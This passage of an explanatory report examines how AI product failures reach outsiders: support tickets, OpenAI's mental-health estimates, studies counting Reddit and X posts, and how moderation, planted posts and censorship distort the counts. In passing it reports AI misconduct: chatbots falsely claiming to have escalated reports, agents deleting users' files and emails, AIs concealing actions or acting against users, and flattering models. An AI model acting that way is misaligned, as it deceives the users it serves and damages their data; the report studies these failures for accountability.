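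Language models probably make these promises because "I've escalated this" is what a customer service agent would normally write next. They can write it without having a tool that sends a report. Adler recommends that companies make their chatbots clearer about what they can and can't do. A deployer could also give the chatbot a working report button to offer the user.

### What the deployer can see and the user can't

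A user who writes to support sees only their own ticket. They can't tell whether a hundred other people sent the same complaint that week, how the company categorised theirs, or whether it closed the ticket because an engineer had fixed the fault. The company has all the tickets and can compare them with its usage logs, which also cover people who never complain and who may be the large majority.

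OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, showed outsiders some of what such logs contain. The table multiplies its estimates by the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman had recently claimed for ChatGPT.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users in a given week | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
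| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several kinds of sign, so adding the rows together would count some people twice. The figures describe what users wrote and do not measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Some of these people were unwell before they used ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. OpenAI's systems can only look for signs in text, so the figures are not diagnoses.

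Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately. OpenAI compares the task to medical testing, where a good test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 100 people in a million are in crisis, and a system detects all of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, it will flag about 1,100 people, of whom only 9% are in crisis. A stricter system would raise fewer false alarms but would miss some of the 100. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer cases, but it does not say whether it corrected the published shares for them.

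OpenAI warned in October that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable. The shares therefore indicate the rough scale better than the exact number of people.

Outsiders could not have worked out even the rough scale of the problem. Eight days before OpenAI published its estimates, Nolan reported that researchers knew of at least 17 people who had fallen into delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. That count isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 560,000, because many people with signs of psychosis will not have developed their delusions through a chatbot. But someone who knew only of the 17 cases could reasonably have thought the problem too rare to study. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how Brooks and others affected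 have since found one another through a support group. They can compare experiences there, but they still can't tell how many affected people haven't joined.

According to the same post, the August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in only 27% of difficult test conversations about mental health, against 92% for the October version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the August model would have done better in ordinary use. Still, people using that model in September had no way of knowing the result.

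What outsiders learn also depends on what the company chooses to publish. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, discussed OpenAI's figures alongside an opinion article that Adler published the day after their release. Adler argued that AI companies tend to release information that makes them look good. The October post partly supports this, because OpenAI presented the figures while announcing that its new model gave 65–80% fewer undesirable responses. But OpenAI also disclosed that over a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning, which a company concerned only with its image would probably not have volunteered.

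A company can have data about failures without knowing what they contain. In early 2025 OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for distress, and when it later gave examples of questions staff ask about support tickets, they were about new features and what drives the volume of requests. Data can also mislead. OpenAI overruled its staff's concerns about the flattering spring model because an A/B test showed that users kept coming back, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

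### How support records become public

A user who files a support ticket usually has a copy and can publish it, as Brooks did. He broke free of the delusion in late May 2025 and then wrote to OpenAI's support. Adler published parts of the correspondence in early October. In December, more than six months after Brooks recognised the failure, his lawyers quoted the correspondence in the publicly available amended complaint, including the support agent's admission that the safeguards had failed.

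Brooks's copy contains only the messages between him and OpenAI. It doesn't show how OpenAI categorized the ticket, who read it, or how many similar tickets had arrived. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so his lawyers may obtain OpenAI's internal records if the case goes far enough. Regulators can also demand them, and the subpoena that 42 state attorneys general sent OpenAI in 2026 covers records on sycophancy. But companies often persuade courts and regulators to keep such documents confidential, and many lawsuits settle before anyone has to produce them.

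Support tickets can become public without a court order if an employee or a hacker leaks them. A leak might reveal a failure pattern that the company had missed or hidden, but it would also expose customers without their consent. The leaker may select only the most damaging tickets, so leaked tickets are a poor basis for estimating how common a failure is.

Court filings also need checking, since a complaint presents one side's case. The complaint in Brooks's suit, for example, misreports OpenAI's October figures by including people with acute suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, which covers only possible signs of psychosis or mania.

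### Why companies shouldn't simply publish their tickets

If OpenAI published its support tickets as they came in, researchers could count failures themselves, but users would lose their privacy. A ticket may contain a name, an email address, payment details and a conversation the user has shown to nobody else. People who report a mental health crisis might lose a job or a custody case if an employer or former partner read the ticket. Many would stop writing to support, and the company would lose their reports too.

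Tickets also contain information about other people. Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was experiencing mania, and the complaint reproduces the remark. Brooks chose to make his story public, but the relatives, patients and colleagues mentioned in other users' tickets have not made that choice.

Removing names from private reports wouldn't always protect the users who sent them. Anyone who knew that Brooks was a recruiter in Ontario and had recently warned the National Security Agency about a mathematical discovery would recognise him from an anonymous transcript. *Scheming in the wild* removed usernames and other identifiers from the posts it studied, but the users had already chosen to make those posts public.

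A deployer could instead publish the number of tickets in each category every month, leaving out categories small enough that someone might identify the people in them. OpenAI's October figures show that a company can describe very private conversations in aggregate without exposing anyone. Any sorting errors would carry over into the counts, though. If a company had filed Brooks's first email under personalisation, its published count for psychological harm would be one too low, and readers couldn't tell.

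## How do removals distort what outsiders can count?

Companies publish few figures about their support tickets, so outsiders who want to know how often AI products fail mostly count public posts. When moderators remove posts, they distort these counts by an amount that depends on which posts they remove and what the outsider is calculating. Deleting two dozen posts about one fault can hide a failure pattern, even though deleting 80% of all complaints about a product can leave a comparison with other products intact.

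### What public posts can reveal

For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a team mostly from Google collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out roughly 575,000 that were about harm from AI, summarised them and sorted them into 12 categories. The total computing cost was about $3,500, which many outside researchers could afford.

User frustration is the largest category, with 45% of the posts, and the researchers regard many of these as routine complaints. But the collection includes 28,238 posts about invented facts and 8,933 about AI agents that took unwanted actions or got stuck in loops. It can also reveal changes quickly. Posts from people grieving for a discontinued chatbot surged within days of OpenAI replacing GPT-4o in August 2025, and again when the company retired it for good in February 2026.

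The researchers tested the model's choices by checking 50 posts it had picked and 50 it had rejected. They report a precision of 70% (the share of picked posts that concerned harm from AI) and a recall of 97% (the share of posts about such harm that the model picked). These percentages imply that the model picked 35 of the 50 posts correctly and wrongly rejected one of the other 50.

The 97% recall is too high for the full collection, where the model rejected nine posts for every one it picked. If one in 50 of those rejections was also wrong, the model missed about 100,000 harm posts and correctly picked about 400,000, for a recall of about 80%. The one-in-50 rate is based on a single error, so the real recall could be well above or below 80%.

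*Scheming in the wild* looked for a narrower set of cases, in which AI systems acted against their users' wishes or concealed what they were doing. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or shock. Posts also had to include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, so that the researchers might see what the AI had written. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 passed. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents, of which 516 scored 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more.

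Two people also scored 52 of the posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. Claude therefore scored about as consistently as a person, but this doesn't show how many of the 895 posts it passed by mistake. Claude passed only about one in 200 of the posts it scored. If it wrongly passed one in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 would be false alarms, and a test on 52 posts would probably not detect an error that rare.

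The AI Incident Database contained "only a small fraction" of the 698 incidents, since few journalists would write about an agent that deleted one programmer's files.

The centre has continued its count through its Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The headline gives a total of 1,664 incidents for 2026, but some may be older, since the observatory's monitoring goes back to November, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). By comparison, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new entries for May, June and July combined in the AI Incident Database, which covers AI failures of every kind.

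The lists also use different units. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to catalogue AI incidents from the news. When newspapers reported the observatory's July count of more than 300 incidents, the monitor recorded the story as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026).

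### How moderation enters the data

*Move Fast and Mend Things* uses posts from an existing copy of Reddit whose operators respect deletions. If someone deletes a post after the copy is made, it can disappear from the data too. The paper gives privacy as the reason but doesn't specify whether the operators treat a moderator's removal like an author's deletion. If they do, the paper's counts exclude posts that moderators removed.

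The researchers also omitted all comments, because their copy of Reddit had only some of them. When a subreddit's moderators send everyone to a megathread, a hundred users who would have written separate posts write comments instead, and the researchers count at most one post. Moderators are most likely to do this during a surge of complaints, so the study may understate surges, which it is otherwise good at detecting. A few moderators could have a large effect, because more than half of the roughly 8,500 posts about grief for a chatbot came from three subreddits: r/CharacterAI, r/ChatGPTcomplaints and r/ChatGPT.

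Another rule excluded posts that didn't explicitly mention an AI tool or that complained only in general terms about account access or company policy. The study still found 19,690 posts about wrongful bans, but that figure would leave out a user suspended by Meta in 2025 who wrote only that Facebook had locked them out for no reason. The researchers also dropped posts of under 50 words, much as some moderators remove complaints that give too little detail.

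The least obvious effect of removals is on which subreddits get studied. The researchers sampled posts from May and June 2026 and kept the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of posts about harm from AI. Suppose a subreddit had 200 posts in the sample, 40 of them about harm, and its moderators had removed 30 of the 40. Its share would fall from 20% to about 6%. If that put it outside the top 1,000, the study would exclude all 18 months of the subreddit's posts, including those the moderators had left up.

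The paper describes all these choices but not how they affect posts that moderators remove or redirect, so the effects on the count are inferences from the method. Its limitations section covers two other problems: Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and language models can misread or oversimplify what people write.

Moderation by deployers matters less for the posts on X, except those about xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok appears in several of the incidents, but *Scheming in the wild* offers no evidence that X removed complaints about it. The researchers give other reasons for under-reporting: programmers may have to keep their employer's work confidential, and less technical users may not realise what they saw was unusual. According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian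 news report, the observatory similarly warns that its later counts depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to describe problems in public.

If moderators remove the same share of reports every month, outsiders will undercount the reports but can still see the trend. For example, if moderators always remove half, the visible count still doubles when the number of reports doubles. If the share removed changes, the trend can be misleading too. Suppose users post 100 reports in each of two months, and moderators remove 20 in the first month and 60 in the second. The visible count falls from 80 to 40, even though the product has not improved.

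This also gives a way to test whether removals could explain a trend. The incidents in *Scheming in the wild* rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. If the actual number of incidents had stayed constant, removals would have had to hide about 80% of them in the first month and none in the last to produce that rise. Wider use of AI agents is a much more plausible explanation, particularly because deployers can delete so little on the site.

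### How removals delay notice

Suppose an average of ten users a week independently report the same fault on a company's forum, and a regular reader will recognise a failure pattern if at least five reports appear in one week. If reports arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a week, the number in a given week follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly $k$ reports is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$. Adding the probabilities for zero to four reports gives the chance that the reader misses the pattern that week. When $\lambda$ is 10, this is about 3%, so the reader has about a 97% chance of noticing the pattern.

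If moderators remove 80% of the reports at random before the reader sees them, an average of two a week remain. These still arrive at random, so the same formula applies with $\lambda = 2$, and the chance that the reader notices the fault falls to about 5%. The table shows the same calculation for more common and rarer faults.

| Reports posted per week | Chance of notice, none removed | Half removed | 80% removed |
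|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 97% | 56% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.02% | Under 0.001% |

Removals make the most difference to whether outsiders notice a fault when it is reported moderately often. Even heavy moderation leaves plenty of evidence of a fault that produces 100 reports a week, as GPT-4o's flattery easily did, while an outsider would almost certainly miss a fault that produces one report a week even if nothing were removed.

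How long the reader takes to notice depends on their memory. If they remember every earlier report, the average wait for the fifth is $5/\lambda$ weeks, and removals lengthen this from half a week to two and a half weeks. With the same removals, a reader who starts afresh each week would wait an average of about 19 weeks for a week with at least five reports. A searchable issue tracker therefore limits the harm from removals, while a busy Discord channel, where old messages scroll out of sight, makes it worse.

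The weakest part of the model is the assumption that posts arrive at random. An update reaches many users on the same day, and people repost striking screenshots. Suppose posts come in groups of five copies and moderators remove whole groups, leaving an average of two posts a week. The chance that a group appears in a given week is then about 33%, much higher than the 5% under random arrival. But five copies of a screenshot are evidence of only one failure, so the reader may recognise a pattern that doesn't exist.

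Researchers can merge posts about the same event before counting, so a moderator who deletes 100 of 112 posts about one event doesn't change the number of distinct incidents. Deleting the only post about an event removes an incident from the count. *Scheming in the wild* counted 698 incidents in 895 posts, 112 of which were about OpenClaw deleting a user's emails. The other 783 posts covered 697 incidents, so at least 611 incidents rested on a single post. If the users who wrote those posts had deleted them before the researchers' search, nearly nine-tenths of the incidents would have been missing from the count.

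The model also treats all reports as equally useful. If a moderator had removed only Stella Laurenzo's GitHub issue about Claude Code, the number of complaints would have barely changed, but other users would have lost the most detailed one.

### Comparing one product with others

A popular product attracts more complaints of every kind, so a high count doesn't show that a particular fault is unusually common. Drug safety specialists have the same problem, because they receive reports of side effects but often don't know how many people took the drug. One of their solutions is the *proportional reporting ratio*, which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a certain side effect with the same share for all other drugs.

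The calculation works for AI products too. Suppose users have posted 1,000 complaints about one chatbot, and 30 describe it inventing legal cases. Of 10,000 complaints about other chatbots, 100 describe the same fault. The shares are 3% and 1%, so the ratio is 3. By a common rule of thumb in drug safety, a ratio of 2 or more is worth investigating if there are at least three reports and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

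If moderators remove 24 of the 30 reports, six remain among 976 complaints. The share falls to 0.6% and the ratio to about 0.6, which makes the chatbot look less prone to the fault than its competitors. Removing only 11 of the 30 would be enough to bring the ratio just below 2. Those 11 are only about 1% of all complaints about the chatbot, so few readers would notice that the forum had fewer complaints.

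Removing complaints indiscriminately does much less damage than removing one kind more often than the others. If moderators delete 80% of everything, 30 reports of invented cases among 1,000 complaints become six among 200. The ratio is still 3 per 100, although six reports are weaker evidence than 30. A filter that blocks the name of a faulty feature would distort the ratio, as would a megathread about one fault if the researcher ignores comments.

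Selective removal can also make a product look worse. Suppose moderators delete half of the 970 complaints about other matters because they are vague or abusive, but keep all 30 reports of invented cases. The ratio rises to 5.8 as a result of good moderation. It also rises, to about 6, if other companies remove half of their 100 reports, and the company that left its users' reports alone then appears to have the biggest problem. Ranking deployers by these ratios could therefore reward the ones that delete the most reports.

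Copied posts distort the ratio in the same direction. If 20 of the 30 reports repeat somebody else's screenshot, removing them leaves ten original reports among 980 complaints, and the ratio is about 1. The researcher has to remove copies from the comparison group as well, or the other chatbots will look worse than they are.

### Estimating the failures on no list

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later making a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. This method, called *capture-recapture*, can also be used to estimate how many AI failures no one has listed.

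Suppose a researcher finds 40 distinct failures on Reddit, an incident database lists 30, and six appear in both. The database includes six of the 40 Reddit failures, or 15%. If it includes the same share of all failures, its 30 entries are 15% of about 200. The formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap: 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. Together the lists contain 64 distinct failures, so about 136 are on neither.

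The estimate is rough because so few failures overlap. An overlap of four would have given 300, and an overlap of nine about 133.

The method assumes that a failure's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Lists of AI failures often break this assumption, because journalists look for stories on Reddit and X, and incident databases rely on journalists. A failure on the Reddit list is then more likely to reach the database, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If this link doubled the overlap from 6 to 12, the formula would give 100 failures when there were 200. The OECD's entry about the July count shows the link directly, since an observatory drew a statistic from posts on X, a news story reported it, and the OECD's incident monitor then added an entry.

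Removals can also make the estimate too low without producing any suspicious overlap. Suppose there are 200 failures and moderators remove every post about 100 of them before a researcher or journalist looks. The lists can then include only the other 100. At the same rates as before, they would contain 20 and 15 failures with three in common, and the formula would give 20 × 15 / 3 = 100. That is the right number of failures that could still be found, but the lists would contain no sign of the 100 that couldn't.

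Other effects push the estimate up. Some users whose posts disappear go to the press, so the database may include the failures that are missing from the forum. Cursor's invented policy, for example, is in the AI Incident Database although the original thread is gone from r/cursor. If this happened with many failures, the two lists would share few entries and the formula would overestimate the total.

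Matching the lists is also difficult. When *Scheming in the wild* merged its posts automatically, the software treated six reports of Claude deleting data as one event. A manual check found that they were separate events, including the loss of a database, a set of bookmarks and a Downloads folder. The same mistake across two lists would create false overlaps and lower the estimate, while failing to recognise one event in two descriptions would raise it. The researchers manually checked only groups of three or more posts, so some errors may remain among the pairs.

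With three or more lists, statisticians can measure and correct for some of the dependence between them. They still can't count failures that had no chance of appearing on any list, so an estimate from public posts is best read as the number of failures outsiders could have found.

### The suppression cases that become known

The same gap affects what outsiders know about suppression itself. The removals of the Cursor thread and of Collin Williams's warning on Reddit, and the filter on "Microslop", became known because someone outside the company's control noticed and could publicise them. None of these cases establishes that a company meant to hide a failure.

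If a moderator deletes the only copy of a report before anyone else has read it, and its author gives up, journalists have no story to find. Successful suppression leaves almost no evidence, so the known cases are overwhelmingly failed attempts. A reader who looked only at those cases might conclude that suppression always fails.

Outsiders can learn little about how often companies try to hide AI failures by counting the attempts that become known. Suppose the public knows of ten attempts, and an attempt becomes known only when it fails. There were probably about 11 attempts in all if 90% fail, but about 100 if 90% succeed. The ten known cases could look the same either way.

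Some attempts to suppress a report succeed only until a leak or a lawsuit exposes them, so the bias is not total. These late discoveries tend to involve failures serious enough for someone to sue over or risk a job to expose. Press coverage is also selective. At least three outlets covered the blocking of a joke, "Microslop", while the automatic closure of a detailed report on OpenAI's forum seems to have received no coverage. To learn how often removals hide real failures, researchers would need a random sample of removed posts from companies' moderation logs, including those whose removal nobody noticed.

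## When does moderation help discovery, and when does suppression fail?

Moderators probably remove far more junk than failure reports. Deleting junk helps people find failures, because most readers can't get through everything on a busy forum. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts in a week, ten of which describe a real fault, and an engineer has time to read 100. If the engineer picks posts at random, they will find about one of the ten reports. Now suppose moderators first delete 900 of the 990 other posts, along with three of the real reports by mistake. The engineer can read all 97 remaining posts and will find seven reports. Moderators would have to delete nine of the ten reports to cancel out the benefit to the engineer.

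Software that sorts posts needs less help from moderators than human readers do. The Google-led team that sorted 5.7 million Reddit posts could have processed more spam with little extra effort, but it couldn't count deleted reports. However, software is no better than people at ignoring posts written to deceive it.

### Planted posts and forged stories

In 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, they said that companies selling these treatments had been covertly posting there so that chatbots would absorb and repeat the posts. Planted posts can cause an AI failure in which a chatbot presents a seller's claims about a peptide as the experience of ordinary users. Moderators may prevent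 this by removing the posts.

The ban also stops honest users from warning each other about side effects or a chatbot's bad advice on peptides. The moderators evidently thought they could no longer tell the two kinds of post apart reliably enough to allow either.

These companies were promoting their own products, but a company could plant complaints about a rival's chatbot in the same way, and moderators would find them hard to spot. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of Reddit moderators, warns that generative AI can produce convincing spam and misinformation in bulk, and that neither people nor software can reliably distinguish AI-written text from human writing. In one secret experiment on a Reddit debating forum, researchers used AI to write as invented people, including a rape victim. Of the 34 accounts they tried to start, 21 received shadow bans within two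 weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else. People kept talking to the other 13 without knowing they were bots.

### Complaints about models that had not changed

Honest users can produce a false pattern too. After OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, Reddit users complained that ChatGPT couldn't see through their phone cameras as it had in the demonstrations, according to examples in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026). OpenAI hadn't released the feature yet, but a reader who counted these posts might have suspected a widespread bug.

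Complaints that a chatbot has become dumber are harder to judge. In 2023, OpenAI vice president Peter Welinder responded to such complaints by saying "no, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber", the German broadcaster DW reported. A year later, users made the same complaint about Claude, and Anthropic replied that it had made no changes, according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*.

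In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether people judge unchanged models more harshly over time. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt and see answers from two models, whose names are hidden until after the vote. Visitors can choose one answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The researchers kept 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which both models were fixed versions.

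For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. When voters did choose a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often throughout 2024, so they had not simply become careless. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and people who arrived in 2024 were harsher on their first vote than people who arrived in 2023. Harder prompts and changes to the website did not explain the rise.

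When tracked one at a time, 17 of the 18 models with enough votes appeared to be getting significantly worse, although none had changed. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly change in votes on other models, the average rise per model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Forum readers can make a rough version of this correction by comparing complaints across chatbots. If complaints about all of them are growing together, users' standards may be rising, while a jump in complaints about only one suggests that something happened to that product.

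Votes on anonymous answers differ from complaints about a paid product. The study also identified voters by network address, so one "voter" could be several people. Because the models on the site improved almost steadily over time, the researchers couldn't show that better models, rather than other changes over time, raised people's standards.

The drift is also too slow to explain a surge of complaints over a weekend, and users who notice a decline are sometimes right. An earlier comparison, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that ChatGPT's underlying model handled some tasks differently in June 2023 than it had in March. The change wasn't necessarily a decline, but some of the users Welinder was answering may have noticed it. A moderator who deleted the Claude Code complaints of 2026 as pickiness would have removed complaints that proved well founded. Asking users for the date, version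 number and exact prompt would do more to separate real faults from false patterns than deleting their posts.

### What moderators noticed in 2025

Moderators read posts that few other people see, so they can be among the first to recognise a pattern. In 2025 the moderators of r/accelerate, a subreddit for enthusiasts of rapid AI progress, began quietly banning users who thought they had made an incredible discovery with a chatbot, or had created or become a god. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that the moderators later announced they had banned "over 100" people for this and had seen an "uptick" that month. They called these users "Neural Howlround" posters, a name that Latin Times (2025) traces to a self-published paper about feedback loops in AI.

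The r/accelerate moderators' announcement received press coverage, but Rolling Stone had already reported in early May on Reddit users whose partners and relatives had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* relayed that story to Futurism readers. The public would still have known about such delusions if the moderators had stayed silent.

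If the moderators of r/accelerate had kept quiet about the bans, a different kind of evidence would have been missing. A relative typically describes one person, while the moderators had seen more than 100 strangers arrive with similar claims. They also liked AI, so they had little reason to exaggerate its harms. Without their disclosure, a researcher who studied the subreddit would have found few deluded posters and might have concluded that the problem had not reached enthusiasts.

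The moderators were not doctors and were judging strangers from their posts, so they couldn't know whether a chatbot had caused a person's delusions or given someone who was already ill a new subject for them. Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, objected that June that such stories look much less alarming beside the number of people who use AI. A hundred bans can't show that an ordinary user is at much risk, but they are better evidence that the same unusual behaviour was recurring, which is enough to justify an investigation.

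LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, kept better records. Its moderators review posts from new users before publishing them. In July 2025 a moderator, Raemon, wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10–20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered in conversation with a language model. A table compiled for another discussion put the average for the previous month at about eight a day, up from less than one earlier, excluding about 80 comments. Eight months later Raemon remembered the original estimate as 15–20. The number of these posts did rise, but Raemon's memory was not a reliable measure of how much.

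LessWrong's *Moderation Log* publishes rejected posts with the reasons for rejecting them. This keeps the posts from cluttering the forum but lets anyone count them and check such claims. Readers of r/accelerate had to trust the moderators' figure.

LessWrong's numbers still can't be used to estimate how common the delusions were elsewhere. One commenter asked several chatbots where to publish this kind of discovery, and all of them included LessWrong in their suggestions. The forum was therefore receiving far more than its share of these users, which made the pattern easier to notice there.

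Raemon also asked for an article that could talk such users out of their beliefs. The resulting article, *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, explains that a chatbot can infer from leading questions that someone wants a spiritual awakening and then play along. It addresses people whose posts LessWrong has rejected and encourages them to try again in their own words. These users would not learn what the chatbot did if moderators removed their posts without explanation.

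By early 2026 these submissions had become less common, and the moderators were seeing more plausible-looking AI-assisted research and disagreeing about some of it. Later, about two new users in one week said that Claude had told them it needed to talk to its creators. Raemon connected this with Claude Opus 4.7, which some of the users had named, and thought it was probably another form of role-play. Two cases are weak evidence, but a moderator who publishes such an observation gives the model's developer something specific to look for.

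Counting public posts by topic would have revealed signs of trouble earlier. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from that subreddit and found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about using it for therapy, began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method, applied retrospectively, raises an alert by October 2024, seven months before Rolling Stone's article. The analysis excluded removed posts, so the trend was visible in what moderators had left up. However, emotional attachment is different from delusion, and in 2024 nobody would have known that this trend deserved more attention than the others.

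### Where users go

When a company keeps complaints off its own forum, users can often complain somewhere else. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. OpenAI's developer forum had a rule against topics about the ChatGPT app, but this made little difference because r/ChatGPT had no such rule. The subreddit received 4,898 posts in about a week, and Dai and colleagues classed 27% of them as complaints about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. Willison (2025) recorded in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that Altman replied on Reddit the day after the launch, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to restore it for paying users.

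OpenAI later invited questions about GPT-5.1 on another subreddit, r/OpenAI, and got more than 1,200 comments within hours. Many users were angry that ChatGPT had been switching them to a different model when a conversation seemed sensitive, according to the technology site The Decoder. OpenAI said that users' downvotes might have hidden some of its answers, since Reddit automatically collapses unpopular comments. If so, users made the company's own explanation harder to find. The Decoder cautions that these users follow ChatGPT far more closely than most people do.

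Some dissatisfied users have gathered on r/ChatGPTcomplaints, where they can compare experiences. The subreddit was one of the main sources of posts about grief in the Google-led study. Its existence doesn't show that moderators drove users out of other communities, since people may also go there because they expect sympathy.

Moving to another community can be bad for users. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes many small Reddit communities of people who post on behalf of mystical chatbot characters. It records 115 cases and gives a guess of between 2,000 and tens of thousands for the total. These communities make the phenomenon easy to study. But when someone suggested a separate website for the people who thought Claude wanted to reach its creators, Raemon replied that they would probably reinforce each other's misunderstandings. A ban may have the same effect if it sends a deluded person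 from a sceptical forum to a credulous one.

Removing content can also draw attention to the removal, as happened when Microsoft blocked the word "Microslop" on the Copilot server. Such cases can't show how often this happens, because successful suppression rarely becomes known. Research on government censorship offers better evidence, because researchers could observe what happened to large numbers of posts and people.

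### Two studies of censorship in China

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built a system to download millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which posts disappeared. They found that censors were no more likely to remove harsh criticism of the state and its leaders than other posts. The censors targeted posts about events that might bring people together to act, such as protests.

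The share of posts that censors removed rose by an average of 27 percentage points during those events and fell slightly during bursts of discussion about policy and other news. According to King and colleagues, censors removed about 80% of posts on such events, whether they criticised or supported the state, and about 10% of posts on other topics. After the artist Ai Weiwei was arrested in April 2011, for example, both posts about him and removals surged, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

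Comparing cases is the closest equivalent to organising a protest on a company's forum. It can help users identify a fault, demand refunds together or find a lawyer. A company could therefore leave up many angry posts and still prevent discovery by removing the threads where users compare cases. Blizzard's ban on discussing penalties has roughly this effect, whatever its purpose. Criticism that stays up is weaker evidence of openness than it seems, unless users can also compare their experiences, as they could in Roblox's threads about age checks.

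The study doesn't show that companies share the Chinese government's priorities. A government that doesn't face competitive elections may tolerate insults, while a company loses sales if potential customers read them. The study's method would apply to companies better than its findings would. Someone who copied a public forum every few minutes could measure whether complaints disappear more often than praise. They would miss anything that a filter blocked before publication, and would need to distinguish posts that moderators removed from posts that users deleted themselves.

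The second study shows how censorship can backfire. China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that VPN Express, an app for getting around such blocks, rose in one day from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. The app also opened sites that China had blocked for years, including Twitter. About 80% of the accounts that new Twitter users first followed were about entertainment or sport. But Hobbs and Roberts found that within two days these new users were discussing Hong Kong about as often as established users.

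These people were trying to get Instagram back, not to defy the censors, and came across political news as a result. Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect" and found it strongest for services that people use habitually and can't easily replace. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) later found that a crisis can also lead people to get around censorship, because they follow the news more closely.

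Locking a whole Discord server resembles the Instagram block, since it suddenly takes away a place that many people visit every day. Users who move to an independent subreddit may find complaints there about faults they hadn't heard of. By contrast, unlisting one report by an unknown user interrupts nobody else's habits, and most people never notice. The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools against internet censorship, makes the same distinction in its account of the Instagram block. It says that China's filtering works most of the time, even though determined people can get past it.

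Leaving a company forum is far easier than evading a national firewall, because the user only needs another website. But users usually have less motive to do it. Blocked Instagram users wanted to see their friends' pictures again, while someone whose bug report vanishes may just cancel the subscription. Friction should therefore suppress reports of minor faults more than reports of severe ones, because a user who has lost a database has more reason to keep trying to report it.

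### Users who can't take a complaint elsewhere

The customer misled by Cursor's support bot could post elsewhere, had an email as proof, and shared the problem with many other users. A removed report is much less likely to resurface if any of these conditions is missing.

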